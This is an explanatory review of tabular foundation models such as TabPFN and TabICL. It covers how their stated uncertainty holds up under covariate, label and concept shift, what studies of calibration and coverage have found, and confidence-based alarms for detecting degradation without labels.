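# Detecting degradation in tabular foundation models

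## How tabular foundation models predict and state their uncertainty

A tabular foundation model is a neural network that predicts a missing column in a table, such as which patients will return or which loans will default, from labelled example rows. Its developers pretrain it on millions of other tables, and it needs no training on the new one. For decades the default tool was gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and need fitting and tuning for each new dataset. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report from Prior Labs, the German company behind the TabPFN models, foundation models replaced them as the top performers on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks within the last year. These models also output a probability or a range with each prediction, which people rely on when they act on the predictions.

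A hypothetical hospital wants to predict which patients will be readmitted within six months of discharge. It gives a tabular foundation model 5,000 past discharges with known outcomes, and the model returns a probability of readmission for each new patient. On past patients held back for testing, 80% of the predictions are right and the average confidence is also 80%. Then a neighbouring hospital closes its geriatric ward, and older, sicker patients start to arrive. The software raises no error, and the probabilities look the same as before. If accuracy has fallen to 65%, the hospital can learn this from the outcomes, but the first full set takes six months, and some outcomes never arrive because patients moved away or went to another hospital. Until then, any warning has to come from the old labelled rows, the new unlabelled rows and the model's outputs.

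### From synthetic tables to a prediction

The main kind of tabular foundation model is the prior-fitted network (PFN), such as TabPFN or TabICL. Developers pretrain PFNs mostly on artificial tables, which they generate with a program. Mindful Modeler's *The rise of tabular foundation models*, an introductory newsletter article, describes a simplified version. The program draws a table size and a number of columns, then a random graph that determines which columns influence which others, and then rows that follow the graph. Such a graph, together with the functions along its arrows, is a structural causal model.

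The training program splits the rows of each artificial table into a support set, whose labels the network receives, and a set of query rows, whose labels it does not. For each query row, the network outputs a probability for every possible label. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The program adjusts the network's weights to lower this loss, then moves on to a new table. According to *Introducing TabFM* (Kong and Das, 2026), Google's model TabFM was trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets.

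This loss makes the output a probability. Suppose the query label is "yes" in 30% of the artificial tables that resemble a given one. An output of 0.3 then has the lowest average loss over those tables.

The network's weights stay fixed after pretraining. The hospital provides its 5,000 discharges as the support set and the new patients as query rows, and the network computes the answers in a single forward pass (one run through its layers). The software still has a step called "fit", a name taken from older libraries, but Mindful Modeler points out that no training happens in it.

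The quantity that the forward pass approximates has a name in Bayesian statistics, the posterior predictive distribution:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid D)\; d\theta$$

Here $x$ stands for the known columns of the new row, $y$ for its unknown label and $D$ for the support set. The symbol $\theta$ stands for one data-generating process, a complete recipe for how rows and labels arise. The term $p(\theta \mid D)$ is the plausibility of that recipe given the support set. It depends on how well the recipe fits $D$ and on how often the developers' program produces it, which is the "prior" in the name. The term $p(y \mid x, \theta)$ is the probability of the label if that recipe were true, and the integral averages over all recipes.

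Suppose there are only two recipes, with posterior probabilities of 90% and 10% given the support set, and they give a certain patient readmission risks of 20% and 70%. The posterior predictive probability is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.25. A PFN learns during pretraining to approximate this probability directly from $D$ and $x$, without computing the sum.

### Why nothing in the output marks a changed table

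The formula uses a single $\theta$ for both the support set and the new row. Pretraining has the same structure. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the generator draws the support and query rows of each pretraining task from the same process. A network that hedged against the possibility of two different processes would have had a higher loss, because that possibility never occurred in pretraining. The network's lack of caution is therefore a result of learning the pretraining tasks well.

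How a change affects the predictions depends on what has changed. If older patients become more common but age and illness relate to readmission exactly as before, the formula stays correct, provided that the prior covers the true process. This is because it conditions on $x$ and does not depend on how often such an $x$ occurs. For patients far from anyone in the support set, predictions from the plausible recipes would tend to differ, and their average would become more uncertain, as it should. But the network only approximates the formula, and its pretraining included few query rows far from their own support set, so its output for such a patient is an extrapolation that pretraining did little to check. If the relation between illness and readmission has changed, even the exact formula gives wrong answers, because $D$ is now evidence about a process that no longer operates.

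TabPFN processes the old rows and the new ones together but has little opportunity to detect a difference between them. Prior Labs describes an architecture in which the network compresses every row into a vector, and the vectors of query rows then draw information from those of the support rows. The documentation for the PyPI package *TabPFN* adds that query rows are conditionally independent given the stored support rows, so splitting a large set of them into chunks leaves the predictions the same apart from rounding. A thousand elderly patients in one deployment batch (a group of new, unlabelled rows) therefore get the same predictions as they would one at a time. Because no step compares the batch as a whole with the support set, no single prediction can reveal a change in the mix of patients when each new patient is individually unremarkable.

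The last layer of the TabPFN-3 classifier makes the point more concrete. Leaving aside that the real model averages over several parallel copies of the operation, the class probabilities are

$$p = \sum_n \alpha_n\, y_n, \qquad \alpha_n \ge 0, \qquad \sum_n \alpha_n = 1,$$

where $y_n$ is the label of support row $n$, and $\alpha_n$ is a weight that grows with the similarity between that row and the new one. The weights always add up to one. A patient who resembles nobody in the support set still gets a full set of weights, and if the least dissimilar support rows happen to share a label, the output lands close to certainty. Only relative similarity counts at this stage: lowering all the similarities by the same amount changes nothing. Earlier layers can counteract this by spreading the weights over many rows with mixed labels, and pretraining encourages them to do so in so far as odd query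 rows occurred in it.

The newest version may be a partial exception. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) mentions a synthetic prior "tuned towards high-cardinality, wide, and grouped data". In grouped data, new rows can come from a subgroup that the labelled rows lack, such as a new hospital, so some of the model's pretraining tasks may contain a difference between support and query rows. Prior Labs has also released variants of TabPFN-3 for out-of-distribution data, meaning rows that come from a different distribution than the support set. According to its *Add v3 OOD checkpoints + README rows*, these variants have the same weights as the standard ones and differ only in how they preprocess the columns. Changes like these may make predictions more robust, but they do not add an output that marks a batch as different.

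### What the stated uncertainty consists of

For classification, the model returns one probability per class, and the highest is its confidence in the predicted class. With two classes, this is at least 50%. For regression, where the target is a number such as length of stay, the model returns a predictive distribution. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of this distribution is a 90% prediction interval.

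Some versions adjust their predicted probabilities afterwards. TabPFN-3 offers temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant to make all probabilities more or less extreme. The ensemble version of TabFM applies Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to observed outcomes. Both methods use labelled rows to correct errors seen in the old data, then apply the same correction to new data, whether or not it is still appropriate.

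A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that among predictions made with 80% confidence about 80% are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences with weights proportional to bin size:

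$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{conf}_b - \mathrm{acc}_b\,\bigr|$$

The overconfidence gap is a simpler measure that subtracts accuracy from average confidence over the entire batch, without bins or an absolute value. The hospital's figures for 200 patients before the change and 200 after it show how the two measures differ.

| | Average confidence | Correct before | Correct after |
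|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most confident predictions | 95% | 90 | 75 |
| 100 least confident predictions | 65% | 70 | 55 |
| All 200 | 80% | 160 (80%) | 130 (65%) |
| Overconfidence gap | | 0 points | 15 points |
| Expected calibration error | | 5 points | 15 points |

Before the change, the confident predictions are 5 points overconfident and the others are 5 points underconfident. These errors cancel out in the gap but not in the calibration error. Afterwards, both bins err in the same direction, so the two measures agree. The gap is the more direct measure for spotting silent failure because it keeps its sign, whereas a calibration error of 15 points could also come from an underconfident model. The calibration error also depends on the choice of bins, and in small batches it comes out above zero by chance even for a perfectly calibrated model.

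For regression, the counterpart is interval coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals. If 90% intervals for length of stay contain the true value for 180 of 200 patients, coverage is 90%, as it should be. If they contain it for 148, coverage is 74% and the intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place. Very wide intervals reach high coverage but are useless, so coverage should be read together with width.

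All of these measures require true outcomes. On a new deployment batch, where outcomes are not yet known, the hospital can compute the model's average confidence but not its accuracy, so it cannot compute the overconfidence gap between them.

### Three kinds of shift, and which of them do harm

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways, $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, and the standard kinds of distribution shift differ in which factor changes.

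In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes but the relation $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. For example, a hospital might get more patients over 80, but an 80-year-old with a given set of illnesses is as likely to return as before.

In label shift, the class frequencies $p(y)$ change while the distribution of inputs within each class, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. Suppose readmissions rise from 10% to 20% of discharges, but the characteristics of patients who return, and of those who don't, stay the same. If a test result is four times as common among patients who return as among those who don't, a patient with that result had a 31% chance of returning at the old rate and has a 50% chance at the new one. A model whose support set reflects the old rate will still predict about 31% for such patients.

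Concept shift is a change in $p(y \mid x)$. If the hospital starts a home-visit programme that keeps frail patients from coming back, the same column values now go with a lower risk. The inputs may look unchanged, so a method that looks only at inputs can miss the shift. Label shift also alters $p(y \mid x)$, as the test result shows, but only through the class frequencies. Real changes are usually mixtures. The closure of the geriatric ward brings in older patients, and it may also bring in patients who differ in ways that no column records, which appears in the recorded data as concept shift.

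Whether a shift is harmful is a separate question from what kind of shift it is. A shift is harmful if accuracy falls by more than a set margin, and benign otherwise, including when accuracy rises. Nguyen and colleagues derive a margin of about 4.8 percentage points from Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true one. They use 1,280 rows and a 5% error probability, and the figure matches √(ln 20 / 1,280) ≈ 0.048. The margin is a statistical cutoff for distinguishing a drop from noise, and doesn't reflect how large a loss a user could tolerate. Bank Marketing, one of their benign datasets, loses 4.4 points, and a hospital might well want to know about a similar loss.

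The definition also depends only on accuracy. If the new patients are harder to predict, and accuracy and average confidence both drop from 80% to 65%, the shift is harmful but the overconfidence gap stays at zero.

### Scoring an alarm

A detector turns each deployment batch into a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Its false-alarm rate is the share of unshifted batches that it flags. A hospital that checks one batch a week with a 5% false-alarm rate should expect two or three false alarms a year.

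A detector that flags every batch catches every shift, so a fair comparison holds the false-alarm rate fixed. The detection rate at 5% false alarms is the share of shifted batches a detector flags when the threshold on its score is set to flag 5% of unshifted batches. For example, if the threshold flags 5 of 100 unshifted batches and 30 of 40 shifted ones, the detection rate is 75%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen shifted batch gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unshifted one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss every shift at a low false-alarm rate. For example, if a detector scores 10% of unshifted batches above every shifted batch and the other 90% below every shifted batch, its AUROC is 0.9. At a 5% false-alarm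 rate it detects nothing, because the threshold has to be higher than every shifted batch's score.

The 5% limit on false alarms applies only to unshifted batches. Under a benign shift, the same detector may raise an alarm on every batch, and for a user those alarms are also false. Nguyen and colleagues, who propose a detector called CALD, therefore separately report the share of benignly shifted batches on which a detector correctly raises no alarm.

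### The models in use in late 2026

TabPFN-3.5 is Prior Labs' current flagship and the default model in its software package. SAP (2026), the German business software company that completed its purchase of Prior Labs in July, announced the model on 15 September 2026 and offers its customers a Plus version, which is faster and adds more support for text and dates. The base model accepts up to a million labelled rows, and Prior Labs recommends at most 6,000 columns. In the company's own tests it ranks first on seven benchmarks, but Prior Labs also reports that tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks still do better on the parts of one benchmark, BeyondArena, where the test rows come from new groups or later dates. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches those ensembles on these parts. Google published TabFM on 30 June 2026, and Google Cloud offers it inside the BigQuery database,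 where one SQL statement returns predictions. TabICL v2, from the French research institute Inria, also appeared in 2026 and now handles regression as well as classification. Mindful Modeler's *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* (2026) recommended it early in the year because it is fast and fully open source. The list of extension models at DuckDB's *anofox tabfm* gives its licence as permissive, and those of TabFM and the recent TabPFN weights up to TabPFN-3 as non-commercial. NVIDIA (2026) followed with Kumo Tabular on 29 September. Tests of alarms lag behind these releases; Nguyen and colleagues used TabICL v2 and the model from Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), which is three releases older than TabPFN-3.5.

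## How well stated uncertainty holds when the data change

Pretraining rewards a PFN for probabilities that match observed frequencies, but only on the synthetic tables that its developers generate. According to the review *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the resulting calibration carries over to a real dataset only if the pretraining prior adequately captures how that dataset arose. Whether the prior does is an empirical question that arises again each time the data change.

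The effect of a change in the data depends on how accuracy and confidence move relative to each other. If both fall by the same amount, the predictions are less useful, but the drop is visible in average confidence. If only accuracy falls, average confidence doesn't show the problem. Accuracy can also hold at 80% while the probabilities become wrong, for example because average confidence rises from 80% to 92%. This wouldn't affect a hospital that only counts right and wrong predictions, but a hospital that sends a nurse to every patient with a risk above 30% would visit the wrong number of people.

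Most tests of tabular foundation models on changed data measured only accuracy, so they cannot show whether confidence fell too. There is more evidence on calibration for unchanged data, and it shows roughly how good the probabilities are before the data change.

### Calibration on unchanged data

Some of the most favourable results come from data that did not start out as tables. In *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran images, texts and sound clips through pretrained encoders, networks that turn each item into a list of several hundred numbers or more. They compressed these lists to a chosen number of columns and gave the rows to TabPFN v2.5 and eight other classifiers, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and boosted trees. They ran 22,820 comparisons across 14 datasets and 11 encoders, varying the numbers of classes, columns and labelled examples.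 TabPFN had the best average rank on both expected calibration error (2.9) and log loss (2.1), the loss that PFNs minimise in pretraining. With 10 classes, 100 labelled examples per class and 96 columns, the average calibration error of the other eight classifiers was 2.1 to 5.3 times TabPFN's, depending on the type of data.

On average, TabPFN had the lowest calibration error with at least 20 labelled examples per class and with up to 96 columns, but it lost this advantage with only five examples per class or with all of the encoder's columns. Zhang and colleagues also found that temperature scaling lowered the other classifiers' calibration errors to the level of unscaled TabPFN. TabPFN still had a lower log loss than any of them, and it regained the lowest calibration error when it was scaled too. For someone who cares mainly about calibration error, much of the benefit is therefore that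 TabPFN needs no separate scaling step.

The quality of the columns also affects calibration. TabPFN's calibration error was between 0.046 and 0.104 on spoken digits represented by an encoder trained on general sounds rather than speech. After Zhang and colleagues finetuned the encoder on the digits, the error fell to between 0.001 and 0.020 with at least 20 examples per class. On newsgroup posts, however, finetuning the encoder raised the error from 0.03–0.06 to 0.06–0.11. Zhang and colleagues also added label noise to the support set, but for that test they reported only how often TabPFN beat the other classifiers on accuracy.

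For numerical targets, Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared TabPFN v2.5 with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a classical Bayesian method that assumes a certain degree of smoothness in the function it estimates and derives its uncertainty from that assumption. The tests used six known mathematical functions with 4 to 40 input columns, 10 or 40 labelled rows per column and two noise levels, as well as two real datasets, Elevators and Pumadyn. The measure of uncertainty was the interval score. For a 95% interval from $L$ to $U$ and a true value $y$, it is

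$$S = (U - L) + 40\,\max(L - y,\, 0) + 40\,\max(y - U,\, 0).$$

A lower score is better. The first term is the width of the interval, and the other two penalise a true value outside the interval in proportion to its distance from it. The factor of 40 is 2 divided by 0.05, the share of values that a 95% interval may miss. Johnson and colleagues divide both the score and the prediction error by the standard deviation of the target and report medians over 20 random training sets. The three functions in this table have the lower noise level.

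| Problem (labelled rows) | Gaussian process: error | Gaussian process: width + penalty | TabPFN: error | TabPFN: width + penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckling (40) | 0.174 | 0.044 + 1.523 | 0.419 | 0.655 + 0.001 |
| Griewank, 10 columns (400) | 0.007 | 0.028 + 0.005 | 0.100 | 0.444 + 0.024 |
| Rosenbrock, 10 columns (400) | 0.337 | 1.194 + 0.394 | 0.105 | 0.467 + 0.033 |
| Elevators (720) | 0.324 | 1.245 + 0.413 | 0.288 | 1.029 + 0.297 |
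| Pumadyn (1,280) | 0.186 | 0.865 + 0.085 | 0.250 | 0.907 + 0.231 |

Neither TabPFN nor the Gaussian process is better throughout. On Buckling, the Gaussian process has less than half of TabPFN's error, but its intervals are so narrow that the penalty for missing the true value makes up nearly the whole score. TabPFN's intervals are about 15 times as wide and almost never miss by much. The Gaussian processes ran with default settings, and a different kernel (the formula that encodes the smoothness assumption) improved them significantly on Rosenbrock, so the Rosenbrock row understates what a specialist could achieve.

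Johnson and colleagues do not report coverage, but the ratio of penalty to width gives a rough substitute. If errors are normally distributed and the 95% intervals have the right width, the penalty should average about a fifth of the width. TabPFN's penalty is well below that on the three functions, which suggests that its intervals there are wider than necessary. On Elevators and Pumadyn, the penalty is 29% and 25% of the width, so those intervals may be somewhat too narrow, or the errors may have heavier tails than a normal distribution.

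TabPFN's big advantage was speed on the larger problems. For the Griewank function with 40 columns and 1,600 labelled rows, fitting a Gaussian process and making 5,000 predictions took about 825 seconds on an ordinary processor. TabPFN took about two minutes on the same processor and about 5 seconds on a graphics card.

De Melo Costa, Popineau and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *High Performance, Low Reliability*. They compared four foundation models (the original TabPFN, its second version, TabICL and Mitra) with boosted trees and other baselines on 112 classification datasets from the TALENT benchmark, each with at most 10,000 rows and 10 classes. They used conformal prediction, which turns probabilities into sets of plausible labels. The method holds back some labelled rows, here 20% of the training data, and gives each a score of one minus the probability the model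 gave to its true label. The threshold is the value that about 90% of these scores stay below. If the threshold is 0.7, the set for a new row contains every class with a probability of at least 0.3.

As long as new rows come from the same distribution as the held-back ones, such sets contain the true label at least 90% of the time on average, however bad the model is. Average coverage is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the model's probabilities. If sets with one label are right only 60% of the time and large sets are always right, the average can still be 90%, even though the confident predictions are unreliable. De Melo Costa and colleagues instead grouped the test rows by the size of their sets, computed coverage in each group and used the lowest value as the score.

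The foundation models got 0.49 to 0.52 on this worst-group score, and the boosted trees got 0.53 to 0.54. The foundation models did better on AUROC, with 0.87 to 0.89 against about 0.86 for the trees. The difference in worst-group coverage is small, and part of it may come from the score itself. A model that is right on 95% of rows has to leave some sets empty, because otherwise coverage would be at least 95% rather than 90%. An empty set never contains the true label, and De Melo Costa and colleagues do not say whether they count such sets as a group. If they do, the score penalises the most accurate models. Nearest neighbours had the lowest AUROC of all (0.815) and the highest worst-group coverage (0.637), which is consistent with this explanation.

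The objection seems weaker for the same paper's 20 synthetic datasets, where heavy noise and overlapping classes should keep many models below 90% accuracy. On these datasets, the foundation models scored 0.61 and the boosted trees 0.84, even though the foundation models again had the higher AUROC (0.92 against 0.89). This is the better evidence that foundation models can be overconfident on noisy tables even when the data have not changed.

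This doesn't necessarily contradict the results on images and text. Expected calibration error averages over all predictions, so a small group of bad ones hardly affects it, whereas the worst-group score depends on such groups. Zhang and colleagues also ran a conformal test, in which TabPFN's prediction sets contained 5.5 of 10 classes on average and covered the true label 99.7% of the time, far above the 90% target. A randomised version of the same procedure, using the same probabilities, cut the average to 1.4 classes with 91.4% coverage. The size and coverage of prediction sets can therefore depend as much on how one builds them as on the model.

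### Missing columns, faulty cells and extrapolation

Data can change by losing a column, for example when a sensor fails or a hospital stops running a test. *TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) simulated this on 12 datasets by removing columns from the test rows and filling the gaps with the average from the training data or the most common category. The TabPFN version it used dates from 2023 and handles only classification, so the TabPFN results cover eight of the datasets. Each figure below is the average share of its original accuracy that a model lost.

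| Share of columns removed | TabPFN, two classes | LightGBM, two classes | TabPFN, several classes | LightGBM, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8% | 6.5% | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| 60% | 16.5% | 24.9% | 13.2% | 27.4% |
| 100% | 30.9% | 35.3% | 38.8% | 55.2% |

TabPFN lost less than LightGBM, a common boosted-tree method, at every level. CatBoost, another boosted-tree method, lost about as much as TabPFN on the two-class tasks, and several ordinary neural networks lost less than either. For classification, Cheng and colleagues measured accuracy and AUROC but not calibration, so their benchmark doesn't show whether confidence falls along with accuracy. It may not, because filling a gap with the average gives the model a complete and fairly typical row, with no sign that a value is missing.

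Leaving the cell blank may work better with newer versions, because TabPFN's second version was pretrained on data with missing values. Papastergios and Gounaris (2025), in *Out in the Wild*, tested that version with three types of error on 67 real datasets. They deleted cells, multiplied numbers by 10, 100 or 1,000 to imitate a mix-up of units, and swapped categories, each in 10%, 20% or 40% of the rows. They measured how far the vectors in TabPFN's last layer moved. The vectors of error-free rows also moved, though in most settings they moved less when the support set was clean. Errors in the support set are therefore a concern even for predictions on clean rows. But a vector can move without changing the prediction or the confidence, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the three outcomes occurred.

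A good predictive distribution should widen when new rows lie outside the range of the support set, so extrapolation is a natural test of stated uncertainty. *Beyond Accuracy* uses two industrial engine datasets to examine the effects of ensemble size and the amount of training data. It also uses synthetic functions, whose true values are known everywhere, to examine uncertainty under noise and compare predictions inside and outside the range of the training data. The abstract calls for model cards and broader benchmarks before engineers rely on these models. It gives no figures for how the intervals behaved outside the range, so the study provides a useful test design but no evidence for any of the three outcomes.

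### Changed class frequencies

Label shift can make a model's probabilities wrong without reducing its accuracy. In the hospital example, 40% of readmitted patients might have the test result, compared with 10% of the others. At the old readmission rate of 10%, a model that uses only this result gives a risk of 31% to patients who have it and 7% to those who don't. Better home care then halves the readmission rate, while the test result remains as common in each group as before. The correct risks are now 17% and 3%. The model still predicts "no readmission" for everyone, and its accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, but its stated risks are about twice as high as they should be.

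*Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) reports a related pattern in TabPFN. Averaged over several datasets and three support-set sizes, the model was well calibrated when both classes were equally common in the support set, but its probabilities shifted further towards the majority class as the imbalance grew. If the test rows contain a more even mix of classes than the support set, even exact Bayesian predictions would shift this way, because they correctly use the support set's class frequencies, which no longer apply. If the test rows are just as unequal, the shift is an error in the network's approximation. The paper proposes a different decision threshold, which can improve decisions but does not change the stated probabilities.

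A correction called DistPFN changes the probabilities themselves. Lee argues in *Mitigating Label Shift in Tabular In-Context Learning via Test-Time Posterior Adjustment* that TabPFN-type models are prone to majority-class bias because they refer to the entire training set explicitly through attention, whereas ordinary classifiers use it only through their fitted parameters. The bias does the most damage when class frequencies change. Access to the training data also suggests a remedy, since the class frequencies of the support set can be counted.

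The textbook correction for label shift multiplies each class probability by the new frequency of the class, divides it by the old frequency and rescales the results so that they add up to one. It requires the new frequencies, which one has to estimate when no labels have arrived. DistPFN uses the model's own prediction for the row in their place. Papernotes, a website that summarises machine-learning papers, gives the formula as

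$$\tilde p(y) \;\propto\; \frac{\hat p(y)^2}{p_{\text{train}}(y)},$$

where $\hat p(y)$ is the model's probability for class $y$, and $p_{\text{train}}(y)$ is the share of that class in the support set. A rare class with a fairly high predicted probability gets a large boost.

With two classes, if a model's probabilities were exactly right for the old data, its predicted odds of readmission are the old base odds times a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the patient's data point towards readmission. The formula squares the predicted odds and divides the result by the old base odds, which gives the old base odds times the square of the likelihood ratio. It therefore keeps the old base rate and counts the patient's evidence twice.

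The hospital example shows the consequences for a shift in the other direction, from a readmission rate of 10% to one of 20%.

| | Model's output | After DistPFN | Correct at the old rate of 10% | Correct at the new rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with the test result | 31% | 64% | 31% | 50% |
| Patient without it | 7% | 5% | 7% | 14% |

The correction goes in the right direction but too far for patients with the result, and in the wrong direction for the others. If there has been no shift, it turns two correct probabilities into wrong ones. A real network that favours the majority class too much may benefit more than this idealised model, because the extra weight on the evidence can offset that bias. A second version, DistPFN-T, adds temperature scaling to the factor that multiplies the original probabilities. The strength of the scaling depends on how much the prediction for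 a row differs from the class frequencies in the support set.

The paper's abstract reports substantial improvements on over 250 datasets under label shift, and continued strong performance without it. According to Papernotes, the experiments kept the test rows fixed and resampled the support set at six strengths to make rare classes more common. The size of the improvement is unclear because Papernotes lists the accuracy of uncorrected TabPFN under the strongest shift as 72.7% in one place and 75.9% in another. These figures show that label shift lowers accuracy and that rescaling recovers some of the loss. They do not measure whether the rescaled probabilities are better calibrated, and the calculation above gives reason to doubt that they are.

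### Nineteen years of a kidney registry

The most informative study of real changes over time is *Beyond Single-Objective Accuracy*, by Campos, Rocha and colleagues, which uses 9.6 million records of 67,267 patients from a Brazilian registry of kidney patients, covering 1997 to 2015. They summarised each patient's year as a row of event counts, kept the 500 columns that were most informative in the years up to 2006, and predicted whether the patient would die that year. For each test year from 2007 to 2015, they retrained three tree-based models on earlier years and gave TabPFN and TabICL a support set of up to about 3,000 rows per class from those years. They also tested a variant described in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, which receives the year of each row and whose pretraining included gradual changes over time.

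The main protocol used the preceding ten years as the training data or support set, and a second protocol used all earlier years. F1 combines the share of predicted deaths that occurred with the share of actual deaths that the model predicted, and a higher score is better.

| Model | Calibration error, ten years | Calibration error, all years | Average F1, ten years | F1 in 2015, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
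| XGBoost | 0.180 | 0.236 | 0.238 | 0.164 |
| LightGBM | 0.177 | 0.189 | 0.247 | 0.178 |
| Random forest | 0.089 | 0.203 | 0.197 | 0.109 |
| TabPFN | 0.215 | 0.205 | 0.221 | 0.103 |
| TabICL | 0.263 | 0.207 | 0.222 | 0.109 |
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | 0.240 | not reported | 0.316 | 0.212 |

All of these calibration errors are large except that of the random forest with ten years of data. The ranking depends on the protocol, with XGBoost better calibrated than TabPFN on ten years of data but worse on all years. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier result from *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, in which TabPFN stayed better calibrated than XGBoost under changes over time. The registry results support that claim only with all years of data.

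However, much of the calibration error may come from the study design rather than from changes in the registry. Campos and colleagues balanced the training data so that deaths and survivals were equally common, but between 4.2% and 26% of the patients in the test data died. A model trained this way should predict a risk of about 50% for a patient whose record contains no useful information, even if the true risk is 10%. This label shift would inflate the calibration error even if the registry were perfectly stable. Campos and colleagues treat the calibration error as a way to compare models and years rather than as an absolute measure.

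In 2012, new billing rules changed how often certain drugs appeared in the records, while the death rate stayed fairly stable. Campos and colleagues describe a sudden decline in all models that year. But in their breakdown by type of shift, the change in inputs did not lower TabPFN's area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model singles out the patients who die. It was 0.209 in 2012 and 0.196 in stable years.

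In 2015, an administrative cut-off truncated the records, so patients had fewer recorded events and the recorded death rate fell from about 10% to 4.2%. TabPFN's F1 was 0.103, less than half its average. A separate experiment in the same paper gives 0.141 for what appears to be the same setting, so the exact figure is uncertain. Some of this drop follows from the lower death rate alone. A model that correctly predicts half of all deaths and wrongly predicts death for 20% of survivors has an F1 of about 0.30 when 10% of patients die and about 0.17 when 4.2% do, although it distinguishes the two groups equally well in both cases.

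There is better evidence that the relation between records and deaths also changed. When Campos and colleagues set the 11 medication columns to zero for all 2015 patients, TabPFN's F1 rose from 0.141 to 0.201, TabICL's from 0.166 to 0.186 and XGBoost's from 0.149 to 0.181. This step did not change the death rate, so the death rate cannot explain the improvement. The models had relied on patterns in the medication records that were misleading by 2015.

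In 2015, TabPFN still placed many patients in the high-confidence range, but fewer of them died than its confidence implied. TabICL was also poorly calibrated. Of the tests on changed data, this one comes closest to showing that accuracy fell while confidence did not, although the balanced support set accounts for an unknown part of the excess confidence.

Drift-Resilient TabPFN is the best candidate for a model whose confidence falls along with its accuracy. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for deaths and survivals, fell by about 3% in 2015, compared with more than 10% for the standard foundation models. The entropy of its predictions, which is highest when the model gives both classes 50%, rose towards 2015. Campos and colleagues suggest that such a rise could serve as a warning, but they report entropy only for this model, so the other models' entropy may have risen too. Drift-Resilient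 TabPFN also had a higher average calibration error than standard TabPFN, even though its uncertainty rose.

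## Alarms based on the model's own confidence

Alarms such as the rise in entropy that Campos and colleagues suggested need only the model's outputs, so a hospital can compute them as soon as it has the predictions. Some of these alarms only signal that a batch looks unusual. Others estimate the model's accuracy on the batch, which is more useful but requires a stronger assumption.

### Confidence, entropy and energy

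Most classifiers first compute a raw score $z_c$, called a logit, for each class $c$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Three common measures of how sure the model is are the maximum softmax probability, the entropy and the energy:

$$\mathrm{MSP} = \max_c\, p_c, \qquad H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c, \qquad E = -\log \sum_c e^{z_c}$$

The maximum softmax probability is the model's confidence in its predicted class. Entropy also depends on the probabilities of the other classes. For example, (50%, 50%, 0%) and (50%, 25%, 25%) have the same maximum, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04. A row is suspicious if the model's confidence is low or the entropy is high.

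Energy depends on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax removes. The logits (2, 0) and (6, 4) both give a confidence of 88%, but their energies are −2.1 and −6.1. Energy can help detect unfamiliar rows if they produce low logits for all classes, and therefore high energy, even when one class is well ahead of the others. If a model's only raw scores are the logarithms of its probabilities, their exponentials add up to one, so the energy is zero for every row. The last layer of TabPFN-3 averages the labels of support rows, which gives probabilities directly, so a useful energy score would have to come from somewhere else in the network.

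When a table has only two classes, as many do, a row's confidence and entropy carry the same information because each can be calculated from the other. Their averages over a batch can still differ. Two rows with confidences of 90% and 70% have the same average confidence as two rows at 80%, but a slightly lower average entropy (0.47 instead of 0.50).

To decide whether to raise an alarm, the hospital averages one of these scores over each batch and compares the result with the averages of unshifted batches. This requires no assumption about accuracy, but it doesn't show how much accuracy has changed.

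### What a fall in confidence measures

The definition of the overconfidence gap can be rearranged into an identity that holds for every batch:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{average confidence} - \text{overconfidence gap}$$

Without labels the gap is unknown, so any estimate of accuracy from average confidence has to assume something about it.

The simplest estimator uses the model's average confidence as its estimate of accuracy, which assumes that there is no gap between the two. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, prove that if the model is calibrated on the new data, this estimate is unbiased (right on average) and consistent (its error shrinks towards zero as the batch grows).

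Many models are overconfident even on old data, and Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed a correction for this. Their difference of confidences (DoC) subtracts the fall in average confidence from the known accuracy on old data:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}} - (\mathrm{conf}_{\text{old}} - \mathrm{conf}_{\text{new}})$$

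The error of the DoC estimate equals the change in the gap, by the identity. If a model is 10 points overconfident on the old data and 14 points overconfident on the new data, average confidence overstates the new accuracy by 14 points, while DoC overstates it by only 4. If the model has no gap on the old data, the two methods give the same estimate.

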